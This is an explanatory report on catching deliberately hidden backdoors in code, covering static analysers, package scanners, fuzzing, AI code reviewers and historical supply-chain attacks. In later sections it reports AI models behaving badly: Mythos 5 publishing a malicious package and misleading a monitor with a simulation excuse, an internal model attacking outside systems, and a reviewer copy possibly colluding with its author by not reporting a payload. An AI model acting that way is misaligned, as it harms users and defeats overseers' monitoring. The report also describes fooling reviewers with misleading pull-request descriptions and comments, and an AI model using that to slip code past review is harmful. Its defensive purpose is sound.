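A static analyser converts source code into a syntax tree, then compares the tree with a list of rules describing dangerous patterns. Early tools did little more, according to *Memoir* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms. Newer ones such as CodeQL and Semgrep can also follow data through a program. In taint tracking, the tool marks all data from untrusted sources, such as web forms, and warns if any of it reaches a sensitive operation without first being made safe.

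Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for a book, and the program inserts the title they type directly into a database query. A static analyser follows the title from the form to the query and warns of SQL injection. It gives the same warning whether the programmer was careless or malicious. It may also warn when the program has already made the title safe. *QASecClaw* (2026) explains that the developers of most analysers accept such false alarms to avoid missing real vulnerabilities.

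Now suppose the library charges a fee for books kept longer than 21 days, but the program charges it after 12. This code involves no untrusted data and no dangerous operation. It is wrong only because it doesn't match the library's policy, which the analyser doesn't have. A payload that changes who gets access or how much someone pays can look just as ordinary.

An analyser has no information about the code's intent. A backup program and a program that steals data both read files and send them to another computer. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, describe this as a gap between capability (what code can do) and intent (what it is for). A tool that warns about every capability produces many false alarms, but requiring strong evidence of intent causes it to miss attacks.

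### Five simple rules against underhanded code

Some fairly simple rules would have caught most of the entries in an early underhanded programming contest. Wheeler examined 40 entries from the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest, whose entrants wrote vote-counting programs in C or C++ that looked correct but miscounted. The study applied five countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Entries caught |
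|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | Turns on a large set of warnings in gcc, a widely used compiler | 15 |
| Limits on macros | Restricts a C feature that replaces pieces of code before compilation | 9 |
| No look-alike characters | Forbids names in which a letter could pass for the digit 0 or 1 | 8 |
| Address Sanitizer | Looks for invalid use of memory while the program runs | 5 |
| Comment rule | Colours comments differently and stops code from following a comment on the same line | 2 |

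Together, the five countermeasures caught 30 entries, or 75%. Twenty-one of those were caught by only one countermeasure, and each countermeasure caught at least one entry that the others missed. Wheeler thought six of the remaining ten would look suspicious to a human reviewer. A seventh should have triggered a compiler warning but didn't because of a bug in gcc. The other three were neither detectable with these countermeasures nor suspicious.

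The 75% is not a good forecast for new code, because Wheeler chose the countermeasures after studying the entries. Wheeler acknowledges this and aims only to show that simple rules can often work. The only checks Wheeler ran were compiler warnings, which caught 15 of 40, or 38%. The other counts are judgements about what each rule or tool would catch.

The study did not measure false alarms on honest code. In many entries, gcc also correctly warned about unrelated mistakes. Wheeler did not count those warnings as detections, but a reviewer who did not know where the trick was would have had to sort through them. The data set is also small, old and limited to two closely related languages. Some of the tricks are impossible in newer languages, which have weaknesses of their own.

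### Warnings about real vulnerabilities

Analysers perform much worse on real projects. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on 320 publicly reported vulnerabilities. The most successful, Rudra, found 19. One reason is that the vulnerabilities belonged to 84 types, and no tool was designed to find more than 18 types. This makes the result less damning for the tools, but projects that rely on them are still exposed to the vulnerabilities they miss.

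The researchers also checked the six tools' warnings on 25 popular projects. Of 1,401 warnings, 1,091 were false. The share of false warnings ranged from 15% to 88.5% depending on the tool, and the tool with the lowest share gave only 20 warnings. These percentages differ from the false-alarm rates given for other checks here, which measure how much harmless code is flagged.

Rust is a young language, and some of the tools misinterpreted its unusual rules for managing memory. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of C and C++ tools in which false warnings ranged from 23% for CodeQL to 77% for SonarQube. *Memoir* reports that rates above 50% are common in real projects and that no existing tool combines wide coverage with few false warnings.

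Tools can also give different results for programs that behave identically but are written differently. Zhang and colleagues automatically rewrote test programs without changing their behaviour, so a reliable analyser should have given the same result for both versions. The comparison exposed 46 faults in the six tools, and developers have confirmed 17 of them. The vulnerabilities in this study were apparently accidental. Deliberate ones are unlikely to be easier to find, since an attacker can choose a type that few tools cover.

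### Poisoned examples in training data

Static analysis can also screen the code used to train a model. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) compared Semgrep with two methods that inspect a trained model's internals. Each training example paired a task description with code that performed the task. The poisoned examples contained no trigger word to search for. Their descriptions were unchanged, and their code still performed the task but was insecure.

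The first internal method, spectral signatures, represents each example by the numbers the model computes when processing it, then looks for examples that differ from the rest in the same direction. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups based on activity in the model's last hidden layer, in the hope that one group will contain the poisoned examples. Improta tried both methods on three small models, with 5% to 20% of the training data poisoned.

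| Method | Poisoned examples missed | Clean examples flagged when nothing was poisoned | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 72–98% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Activation clustering | Usually more than 30% | 1–61%, depending on model and settings | 0.40 |
| Semgrep | 38–42% | 8% | 0.70 |

Semgrep did best, probably because the insecure code itself was the only clue. But all three best scores come from data that was 20% poisoned, which is unrealistically high. At 5%, Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned and its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about one flag in 120 would be correct.

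A company that screens training data can tolerate false alarms better than a maintainer can, because it can discard whatever the tool flags. Losing 7% or 8% of the clean examples may be acceptable. The larger problem is that roughly 40% of the poisoned examples remain. The data set had only 1,610 pairs of descriptions and code, and the models were far smaller than current ones, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

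### Scanners for malicious packages

Scanning packages is easier than analysing code for one subtle flaw, because attackers often write the whole package to steal data or run commands. Package scanning also matters more in one respect, because no maintainer has to approve a new package on PyPI, as the Mythos 5 attack showed, or on npm, the JavaScript registry.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 npm scanners, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. The table shows four results that illustrate the range. The false-alarm rates are calculated from their published figures, and the last column assumes that one package in 1,000 is malicious.

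| Scanner | What it relies on | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any use of sensitive operations | 98.7% | 86% | 1 in 870 |
| IntelGuard | A language model supplied with reports on known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% | 1 in 17 |
| GuardDog | Rules and taint tracking | 89.9% | 2.5% | 1 in 28 |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow rules | 46.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 3 |

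Packj has the highest detection rate but is almost useless on its own because it also flags most harmless packages. GENIE misses more than half of the malware, but it raises few enough alarms that a registry could investigate them all. The harmless packages in the test were popular, and popular packages tend to set off more false alarms than average, so the scanners might do somewhat better on ordinary uploads.

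Combining two scanners helps less than their separate results might suggest. The best pair, which flagged a package if either tool did, raised the detection rate from 93.8% for IntelGuard alone to 97.2%, but nearly doubled the false-alarm rate, to about 2.8%.

Results from live use are encouraging. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Set to flag about 0.1% of harmless packages, it found an average of 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a similar trial in which the scanner flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages, and 113 of those were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demonstrations and six were pranks.

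These trials show that a scanner can monitor a whole registry without overwhelming the people who check its alarms. They also suggest that at least one or two in every 1,000 new PyPI packages are malicious, at least ten times the rate assumed for pull requests in the earlier example. But neither trial had a way to count the malicious packages its scanner missed, so their detection rates are unknown.

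The benchmark rates probably also overstate how well the scanners work. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion techniques, presumably because npm does not scan packages before publishing them. Rates can also change quickly. One machine-learning scanner detected 87% of malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023, because malware had become simpler and looked more like normal code. A latent backdoor inside an otherwise useful project would probably be harder to find than most of these packages.

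### Why full test coverage is not enough

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. It can catch the library's incorrect fee, because whoever writes the test has to supply the correct one. But if a coding agent writes both the program and its tests, it may put the same wrong number in both.

Of the 40 contest entries that Wheeler studied, 31 miscounted votes on any date, and good tests would expose all of them. The other nine were latent backdoors that depended on the date, so a test run on any day other than election day would probably show nothing wrong. Static checks don't run the code, so the date doesn't affect them, and compiler warnings and the rules on macros and look-alike characters caught six of the nine.

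Developers often judge their tests by coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a payload could be in a line that no test runs. But even tests with full coverage can miss a fault, because a line that works with one input may fail with another. Suppose the library's program divides the number of people waiting for a book by the number of copies on the shelf. A test with three copies runs that line without error, so the line counts as covered, but the program fails when there are no copies on the shelf.

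*The Impact of Magma* (2026), which describes a benchmark for software-testing tools, distinguishes between reaching a bug and triggering it. A test reaches a bug by running the faulty line, but triggers it only if the program also has the particular data that makes the line go wrong. A latent backdoor also needs a particular condition to trigger it, but its author chose that condition and had good reason to choose one that tests would not meet.

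### Fuzzing for backdoors

Fuzzing tries far more inputs than a person could write. A fuzzer generates inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the program, and makes small changes to them to reach more. This search still depends on coverage. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) started with 160 pieces of JavaScript known to trigger vulnerabilities and about 3,000 harmless ones, and kept only those that increased coverage. This filter discarded many of the 160 because they ran the same code as harmless inputs.

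Fuzzers have become better at meeting rare conditions. Guessing a particular four-byte value all at once could take 4.3 billion attempts, but a fuzzer that can detect when each byte is right needs at most 1,024. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates what value would lead down each path. *Symbolon* (2026) combined it with automatic rewriting of the code and fully covered 50 of 53 small programs containing "logic bombs", code that waits for a condition. That was 38 more than plain symbolic execution managed, but real projects are much larger.

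Even when a fuzzer triggers a backdoor, it may not detect it, because fuzzers mainly detect crashes and a well-made backdoor does not crash the program. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing how a program responds to similar inputs. For example, all wrong passwords should lead to an error message, so if one of them makes the program run a command instead, something is probably wrong.

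ROSA first fuzzes the program for a minute to collect examples of normal behaviour. It then keeps fuzzing for hours and matches each new input with the earlier one that took the most similar path through the code. For both inputs, it records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file or starting another program. If the types of call differ, ROSA reports the new input for a person to check.

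In tests on 17 backdoors, seven from real software and ten planted by a colleague of the researchers, ROSA found each one at least once. It took an hour and a half on average and succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. Someone had to check about seven suspicious inputs per run. A competing static tool found four of the 17 and produced 44 times as many false alarms.

This is one of the best results for any automatic check on latent backdoors, but it has limits. The researchers left out the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, because only someone with the attacker's private key could trigger it, and no fuzzer could guess that key in a reasonable time. ROSA would also probably miss a program that gave a vote to the wrong candidate, because that program would make the same types of system call as a correct one.

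Fuzzing also depends on a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a study of catching backdoors when developers submit changes, measured coverage for 337 changes in 12 open-source projects. On average, fuzzing ran only about 32% of the lines it could in principle have reached, mostly because the projects' harnesses were limited. With modern harnesses, coverage of the changed code was typically close to complete. Better harnesses therefore seem worthwhile, though running a line does not guarantee triggering a payload hidden there.

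### Predicted execution traces

An execution trace is a step-by-step record of what a program does. ROSA runs the program and records part of its trace. *The Double Life of Code World Models* (Sahoo, 2025) proposed a method that never runs the suspect code. It creates several variants of the program that should behave identically, for instance by renaming variables, and has a language model predict each variant's trace. If the predictions differ too much, the method rejects the program.

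In tests on 60 malicious and 40 harmless programs, with three to 20 variants of each, the method rejected 98.8% of the harmless programs but only 83.8% of the malicious ones. Rejecting every program would have caught all the malicious ones with hardly any more false alarms. A simple search for suspicious patterns found 51.7% of the malicious programs without flagging any harmless ones, so the malicious code in many of them cannot have been very well hidden.

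The paper's subtitle promises to unmask malicious behaviour "provably". Its argument starts from *M*, the number of possible traces, and *N*, the number of programs that rewriting can produce. It gives the probability that a backdoor remains consistent across *k* variants as

(*N*/*M*)^(*k* − 1).

If *M* were 1,000 times *N*, three variants would reduce the probability to one in a million, so an attacker would need about a million attempts to find a backdoor that passed. Sahoo acknowledges that this assumes perfect trace predictions and a uniform relationship between programs and traces, neither of which holds in practice. The prediction errors help explain why the method rejected so many harmless programs.

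The formula also treats the variants as independent, which is a more basic problem. The rewrites are supposed to preserve everything a program does, including any hidden behaviour, so perfect predictions would agree for both a backdoored program and a clean one, and the method would accept both. Sahoo suggests also running the code in a sandbox, which would remove the prediction errors, but catching the backdoor would still require an input that triggers it.

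## How reliable are AI reviewers against deliberate concealment?

AI reviewers are now very good at finding ordinary vulnerabilities, but there is much less evidence that they can catch deliberate concealment. In an early 2026 test, the best models found about half the backdoors researchers had planted in compiled programs, and those backdoors were fairly obvious. In another study, changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities got past an AI reviewer in 15 of 17 cases when they came with a reassuring description. Hiding the description and telling the reviewer to ignore the author's claims restored detection in almost every case. These tests used models well behind those of late 2026, and there appears to be no published detection rate for current AI reviewers on hidden payloads in pull requests.

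### What an AI reviewer can check

Unlike a static analyser, an AI reviewer can compare a code change with the author's description of it. If a pull request is described as a spelling fix but also changes who can log in, the mismatch is suspicious even if no line breaks the analyser's rules.

The reviewer can also look elsewhere for the project's intentions. In the library late-fee example, it might find the correct rule in a README or an old test. Many AI reviewers are agents that search the project's files, read its history and look things up on the web before commenting, according to *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026). Some projects let such agents approve changes themselves.

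AI reviewers can also notice when something is missing, whereas most analysers' rules describe something dangerous that is present. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that the issues Claude found across 25 projects included silently disabled protections. If an attacker disabled a protection deliberately, the result would look the same.

### Skill at finding real vulnerabilities

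The strongest evidence of skill comes from large searches of existing code. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

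The 90.6% is the share of checked alarms that were real. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the model missed or counted how much harmless code it left alone, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. The 90.6% also may not apply to the unchecked findings. By late May, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* raises a similar concern about the model's unfiltered output, and notes that researchers have seen similar models detect nearly every real bug while also reporting plausible flaws in correct code.

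Other projects have also had to filter heavily. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Some of the discarded findings may have been duplicates, so this doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but sorting them still took work.

AI-generated bug reports have improved quickly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for bug reports in February 2026 after receiving large numbers of invented ones. By October, his *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described the new reports as high in quality as well as volume. But he wrote that AI was "still weak at understanding security context", and many reports concerned real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Each report takes hours to days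 to assess, so a technically correct one can take a maintainer longer than an obviously false one.

These results are encouraging for catching payloads that copy common mistakes. But nobody wrote the flaws in these projects to deceive a reader, and a long search of a whole project is different from a quick check of one pull request.

### Planted bugs and backdoors

In 2024, OpenAI tested AI reviewers on deliberately inserted bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into samples of that code by hand and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers trained CriticGPT on examples like these and tested it on others. It caught roughly 85% of the inserted bugs, while people paid to review the same kind of code caught about 25%.

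CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. People who reviewed code with its help caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. They therefore contributed mainly by rejecting bad criticisms, not by finding bugs the model had missed. This suggests that a person can help by checking an AI reviewer's alarms, but gives little reason to expect that person to find what the AI reviewer overlooks. The samples were short answers to users' requests, so neither the model nor the people had to search a large project.

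In a more demanding test, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (February 2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues added backdoors to real open-source network software, such as web servers, and compiled it. They gave AI agents the compiled programs and analysis tools, but not the source code. In most tasks, an agent had to identify the function that contained the backdoor, so a vague warning did not count as a detection.

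Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 found the most backdoors, 49% each, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also flagged 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% and raised no false alarms, which may make it the most useful of the three. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and some of them test other skills. With so few clean programs, a model could score 0% even if its true false-alarm rate were several percent.

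If one program in 1,000 contained a backdoor, about one in 350 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's alarms would point to a real one. Grabowski and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 28% across models and think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%.

Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified the system command it ran, but attributed the command to a legitimate feature. It never checked where the command's text came from, so it missed that an outsider could supply it. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite error, reporting a backdoor in code that handled an ordinary numerical setting. Its explanation was detailed and plausible, but the program did none of what it described.

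Detection rates depended heavily on how much reasoning a model used. Quesma lists a rate of 46% for GPT-5.2-Codex at an extra-high reasoning setting and 9% without it. A company that runs an AI reviewer on every pull request has a financial reason to choose a cheaper setting, so its detection rate could be far below the best published one.

It is hard to say whether these tests make AI reviewers look better or worse than they would on pull requests. Compiling a program removes most of its names and all of its comments, which makes it harder to understand. But Grabowski and colleagues told the agents to look for backdoors, which they had made no great effort to hide. They thought a skilled human analyst could have spotted the backdoors relatively easily. Models have also improved quickly. The best one available in March 2025 found 21%, less than half of what the best one found 11 months later.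 Models from late 2026 would probably do considerably better, but nobody seems to have published results for them.

### Reassuring descriptions

The author's description can also mislead an AI reviewer that reads it. Mitropoulos and colleagues studied this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit one's expectations. They gave four models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed such a vulnerability. Some requests were neutral, and others suggested or stated that the code did or did not contain a vulnerability.

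The first two columns of figures in the table compare the results of a neutral request with those of one that firmly stated the code was free of a particular type of flaw.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Real flaw identified | Repaired files flagged, neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 31.2% → 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 19.8% → 5.3% | 68.4% |
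| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 40.5% → 36.8% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 32.8% → 29.1% | 95.2% |

The study's headline result is that detection fell by 16 to 93 percentage points. It counts a detection whenever a model called a vulnerable file vulnerable, whatever reason the model gave. But with a neutral request, the models flagged repaired files almost as often as vulnerable ones, so a flag was hardly any evidence that a file was vulnerable. Much of the fall came from models no longer raising complaints unrelated to the real vulnerability.

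The researchers also checked by hand whether each model had identified the actual vulnerability. By that measure, detection fell by about 4 to 28 percentage points, so some models are clearly much easier to mislead than others. GPT-4o-mini went from finding about a third of the flaws to finding almost none. Gemini and DeepSeek each found the flaw in nine fewer files out of 247, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

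Telling the models that a vulnerability was present helped less than reassurance hurt. Being told this led GPT-4o-mini to flag 29 files that it had passed or misjudged after a neutral request, but reassurance led it to stop flagging 231. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, a security prompt helped human reviewers much more, perhaps because many of them had not been thinking about security, while these models already treated nearly everything as suspicious.

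In a second study, the researchers put the reassurance in the text accompanying a pull request, as a real attacker would. Each request undid an earlier security fix and presented this as an improvement. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that a person consults during review, rejected 22 of the 34 changes, recommended accepting six, and gave mixed advice on six. The researchers had chosen these 34 because all four models in the first study had missed them after strong reassurance, so Copilot might do better on a more typical set.

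Researchers tested Claude Code as an autonomous reviewer on 17 past vulnerabilities in ten real projects, which they copied into an isolated environment. The simulated attacker could read the reviewer's feedback and revise the description of a change up to three times. Claude Code approved nine of the changes at the first attempt. By the end, misleading descriptions had succeeded in 15 of the 17 cases (88%).

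The rates for Copilot and Claude Code are not comparable, because only Claude Code faced an attacker who could try again. The 88% may be more realistic for a public project whose review instructions anyone can read. A human reviewer might become suspicious if the same change came back with a new explanation, but an automated reviewer that starts afresh each time has no record of the earlier attempt.

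### How to restore detection

Mitropoulos and colleagues asked Copilot to ignore the title, description and commit messages and judge only the changed code. It then correctly rejected all 12 changes that it had previously accepted or been unsure about.

Claude Code approved 16 of 17 vulnerable changes when they came with misleading pull request descriptions, including one that it also approved without the misleading description. When the researchers removed the descriptions, it rejected 11 of the 16. When they also told it to ignore commit messages and similar information, it rejected four of the remaining five. Counting the change it had never accepted, it now rejected 16 of 17, or 94%. The one it still missed caused a vulnerability only in unusual configurations.

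Removing the description was not enough because the attacker's claims also appeared elsewhere. In at least two of the remaining cases, the reviewer repeated an explanation from a code comment the attacker had added. The instruction was also imperfect, since some reviews still referred to information they were supposed to ignore. It is safer to remove the author's claims before the reviewer sees them and use the instruction for any that remain.

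Every pull request in the experiments with the remedy was malicious, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The first study suggests that this is a real possibility, since models there also flagged most repaired files. Before relying on the remedy, a project should try it on a few hundred ordinary changes and count how many it rejects.

The researchers also ran the second review only when the first had failed. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so simply repeating the first review might have recovered some of the 12 Copilot cases. But repetition alone is unlikely to explain the recovery of all 12.

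Without the author's description, however, a reviewer doesn't know what a change is for, so it can't notice that the code does something else. A sensible compromise would be to review each change twice. The reviewer would first see only the code and write down what it does and what could go wrong, then compare that account with the description. A project could run the first pass in a separate session so that the description cannot influence it. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would keep the main advantage of an AI reviewer while removing its most obvious weakness.

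Mitropoulos and colleagues suggest that projects consider dropping automated security review for contributors they don't trust, because it may create false confidence. That seems too strong if the automated reviewer's objections are useful. A project could let it block changes but never approve them, so that a change with a misleading description would still need to pass human review.

### Comments and names

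An author can also influence an AI reviewer through the code's appearance. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether programs correctly solved programming problems. They used 200 problems for each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They then changed features that didn't affect what the programs did, such as comments and variable names, and asked again. The changes influenced every model's judgments.

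For someone looking for payloads, the most important error a model can make is accepting bad code. GPT-4o correctly rejected 57% to 63% of the incorrect programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, but only 44% to 51% when a comment vouched for the code. It therefore accepted about half of the incorrect programs with the comment and about 40% without it.

The study's most striking figure, a 26.7-point fall in accuracy, comes from GPT-4o rejecting correct programs, not accepting incorrect ones, after the researchers added comments that described the wrong task. The same comments made it 15 to 19 points better at rejecting incorrect programs, so they seem to have made it more likely to reject code in general. That would be partly justified in a code review, because a comment that doesn't match the code is a good reason to look more closely.

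Asking a model to write test cases before judging a program did not remove these biases. The models in the study dated from 2025 or earlier, but more advanced reasoning does not appear to fully remove them either. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models, including some trained to reason at length before answering, and found all of them sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers.

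Stripping comments from the reviewer's copy of the code would prevent claims in them from misleading the reviewer. Standardising names, which Mitropoulos and colleagues also suggest, is riskier. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random strings, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for incorrect programs rose by 2 to 8 points. A tool that standardises names could therefore make the reviewer less reliable, so a project should measure the effect before using one.

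### When author and reviewer share a model

A company may use the same model, or two versions of it, to write and review code. This is convenient, but the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. If a model writes an insecure line because its training data made that line look normal, another copy may treat it as normal too.

The same problem limits the benefit of adding more AI reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of payloads, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers that always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is

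*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of hidden payloads and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12%. With a correlation of 1 they miss 20%, because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

No public experiment seems to have measured *ρ* for an author and a reviewer that share a model, but there is some indirect evidence. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models acting as judges favoured outputs that resembled their own. Chen and colleagues found that natural backdoors could carry over between models that shared training data or architecture. Neither result shows how many payloads a company would miss by using the same model to write and review its code.

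Models from different developers seem to notice different things. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) describes how the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. On average, each model found about 39% of the 121 issues.

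This pattern is almost exactly what three independent reviewers would produce if each had found about 16% of 290 issues. The expected counts would be about 100 issues found by only one reviewer, 19 found by exactly two, and one found by all three. The calculation assumes that every issue is equally easy to find, which can't be true, so the total of 290 is only an illustration. Still, it suggests that the three models together may have missed many issues.

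The models may also have looked in different places, since there was far more code than in a typical pull request. Their results might have overlapped much more if they had all examined the same 50 lines. Echo sells software security and tested only three projects. Still, using a reviewer from a different developer is a cheap precaution. GLM-5.3 cost about $22 to run, compared with $303 for Mythos 5.1, and found validated issues that Mythos 5.1 missed. But each extra reviewer also adds false alarms, and GLM-5.3 was the worst of the three at judging which issues an attacker could exploit.

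Using a reviewer trained differently from the model that wrote the code offers less protection if that model is hiding something on purpose, because it can choose a payload that many reviewers would miss. A reviewer that is a copy of the author might also share the goal that led the author to hide the payload, so it could recognise the payload and not report it. In control evaluations, which test safeguards against a model that is deliberately trying to cause harm, AI reviewers have generally caught a useful share of planted flaws but missed too many to be the only safeguard.

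### A monitor misled by a model's reasoning

AI reviewers can also examine the record of an agent's session. This record can include the agent's chain of thought, which might reveal an intention that the finished code does not. But the agent also wrote this reasoning, so it can mislead a reviewer in much the same way as a reassuring description of the code.

Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. One safeguard was an offline monitor, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the event, followed by a second filter. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. It had treated Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation as a reason to allow its actions.

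The researchers then removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results. The share of actions it flagged as harmful rose to about 50%. This suggests that the excuses in the reasoning were the main problem, rather than a blind spot shared by the author and monitor, which were both Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that future models which reason in this way could be harder to oversee.

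But always removing the reasoning would not be a good fix. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model attacked outside systems and eventually recognised that they were real. The offline monitor would have flagged that case, but probably only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. When the monitor was given the actions without the reasoning, it flagged nothing. Anthropic thinks this may be because the transcript alone did not make the harm clear.

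A company that keeps session records could therefore run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. That would have caught both incidents. It would also flag at least as many harmless sessions as either run alone, so the company would need to measure the combined false-alarm rate before running both checks on every session.

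## What exposes a payload after review has missed it?

Side effects expose many of the payloads that reviewers miss. In three well-documented attacks, the first clues were an unexpected warning message, a second phone on an employee's account, and logins that took half a second too long. These payloads lasted between 33 days and almost ten months. In a fourth attack, an automatic check flagged the payload within about a day. Other safeguards check where a program came from or limit what it can do. Most of them can work even if nobody reads the payload, but each is ineffective against some kinds of payload.

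### Four backdoors planted by people

All four payloads were latent backdoors planted by human attackers. The table shows the time from the day the working payload was in place (for XZ Utils, its first release) to the day someone recognised it or, for SolarWinds, told the company about it.

| Attack | Where the payload sat | Planted | Recognised | Time hidden | First clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
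| Linux kernel | A secondary copy of the source code | 4 November 2003 | 5 November 2003 | About 1 day | A file that failed an automatic check |
| event-stream | A published package that it depended on | 5 October 2018 | 20 November 2018 | 46 days | A warning about an outdated function |
| SolarWinds Orion | The program that came out of the build server | 20 February 2020 | 12 December 2020 | 296 days | A second phone on an employee's account at a customer |
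| XZ Utils | Test files and the release archive | 24 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 33 days | Slow logins and errors from a memory checker |

In 2003, Linux developers kept the official source code in BitKeeper, with a copy in another system, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) describes how someone apparently broke into the server that held the copy and added two lines. They looked like error checking but could give a program full control of the machine. *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003) reported that an automatic check had flagged the file after a routine transfer. The attacker's entries also lacked the reference to a BitKeeper record that every genuine change carried. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, wrote that the change could not have reached an official release, because the people who sent him code did not use the copy.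 Another developer thought a Linux distribution that built from the copy might have shipped it.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on event-stream, a JavaScript package with well over a million downloads a week. The package's maintainer gave publishing rights to a stranger who had offered to help. The stranger made some harmless changes, then added a new package as a dependency. A malicious version of that dependency came out almost a month later, and projects that used event-stream fetched it automatically. It targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, and stole the keys of users with large balances. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, Copay first said that it had released no version containing the code, then confirmed that it had.

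SolarWinds makes Orion, which companies and governments use to manage their networks. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019. That October, the attackers inserted harmless code into an Orion release as a test, and customers received it without anyone noticing, according to Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign*. In February 2020 they installed a tool that replaced a source file during the build, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). The build server then signed the backdoored program with SolarWinds' genuine certificate. Reviewing every line in the company's repository would not have revealed the backdoor.

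The security company FireEye found the payload in SolarWinds software while investigating a break-in to its own network. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, describes an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but FireEye checked and found that the employee had not registered one. More than 100 people worked on the investigation. After running out of other leads, they took apart the company's SolarWinds software and went through 50,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020).

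Many Linux systems include the compression tool XZ Utils. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how an attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to it for more than two years. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan became a maintainer too. The attacker hid most of a backdoor in test files, which nobody expected to be readable. Another piece was only in the release archive that Linux distributions download, not in the public repository. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in.

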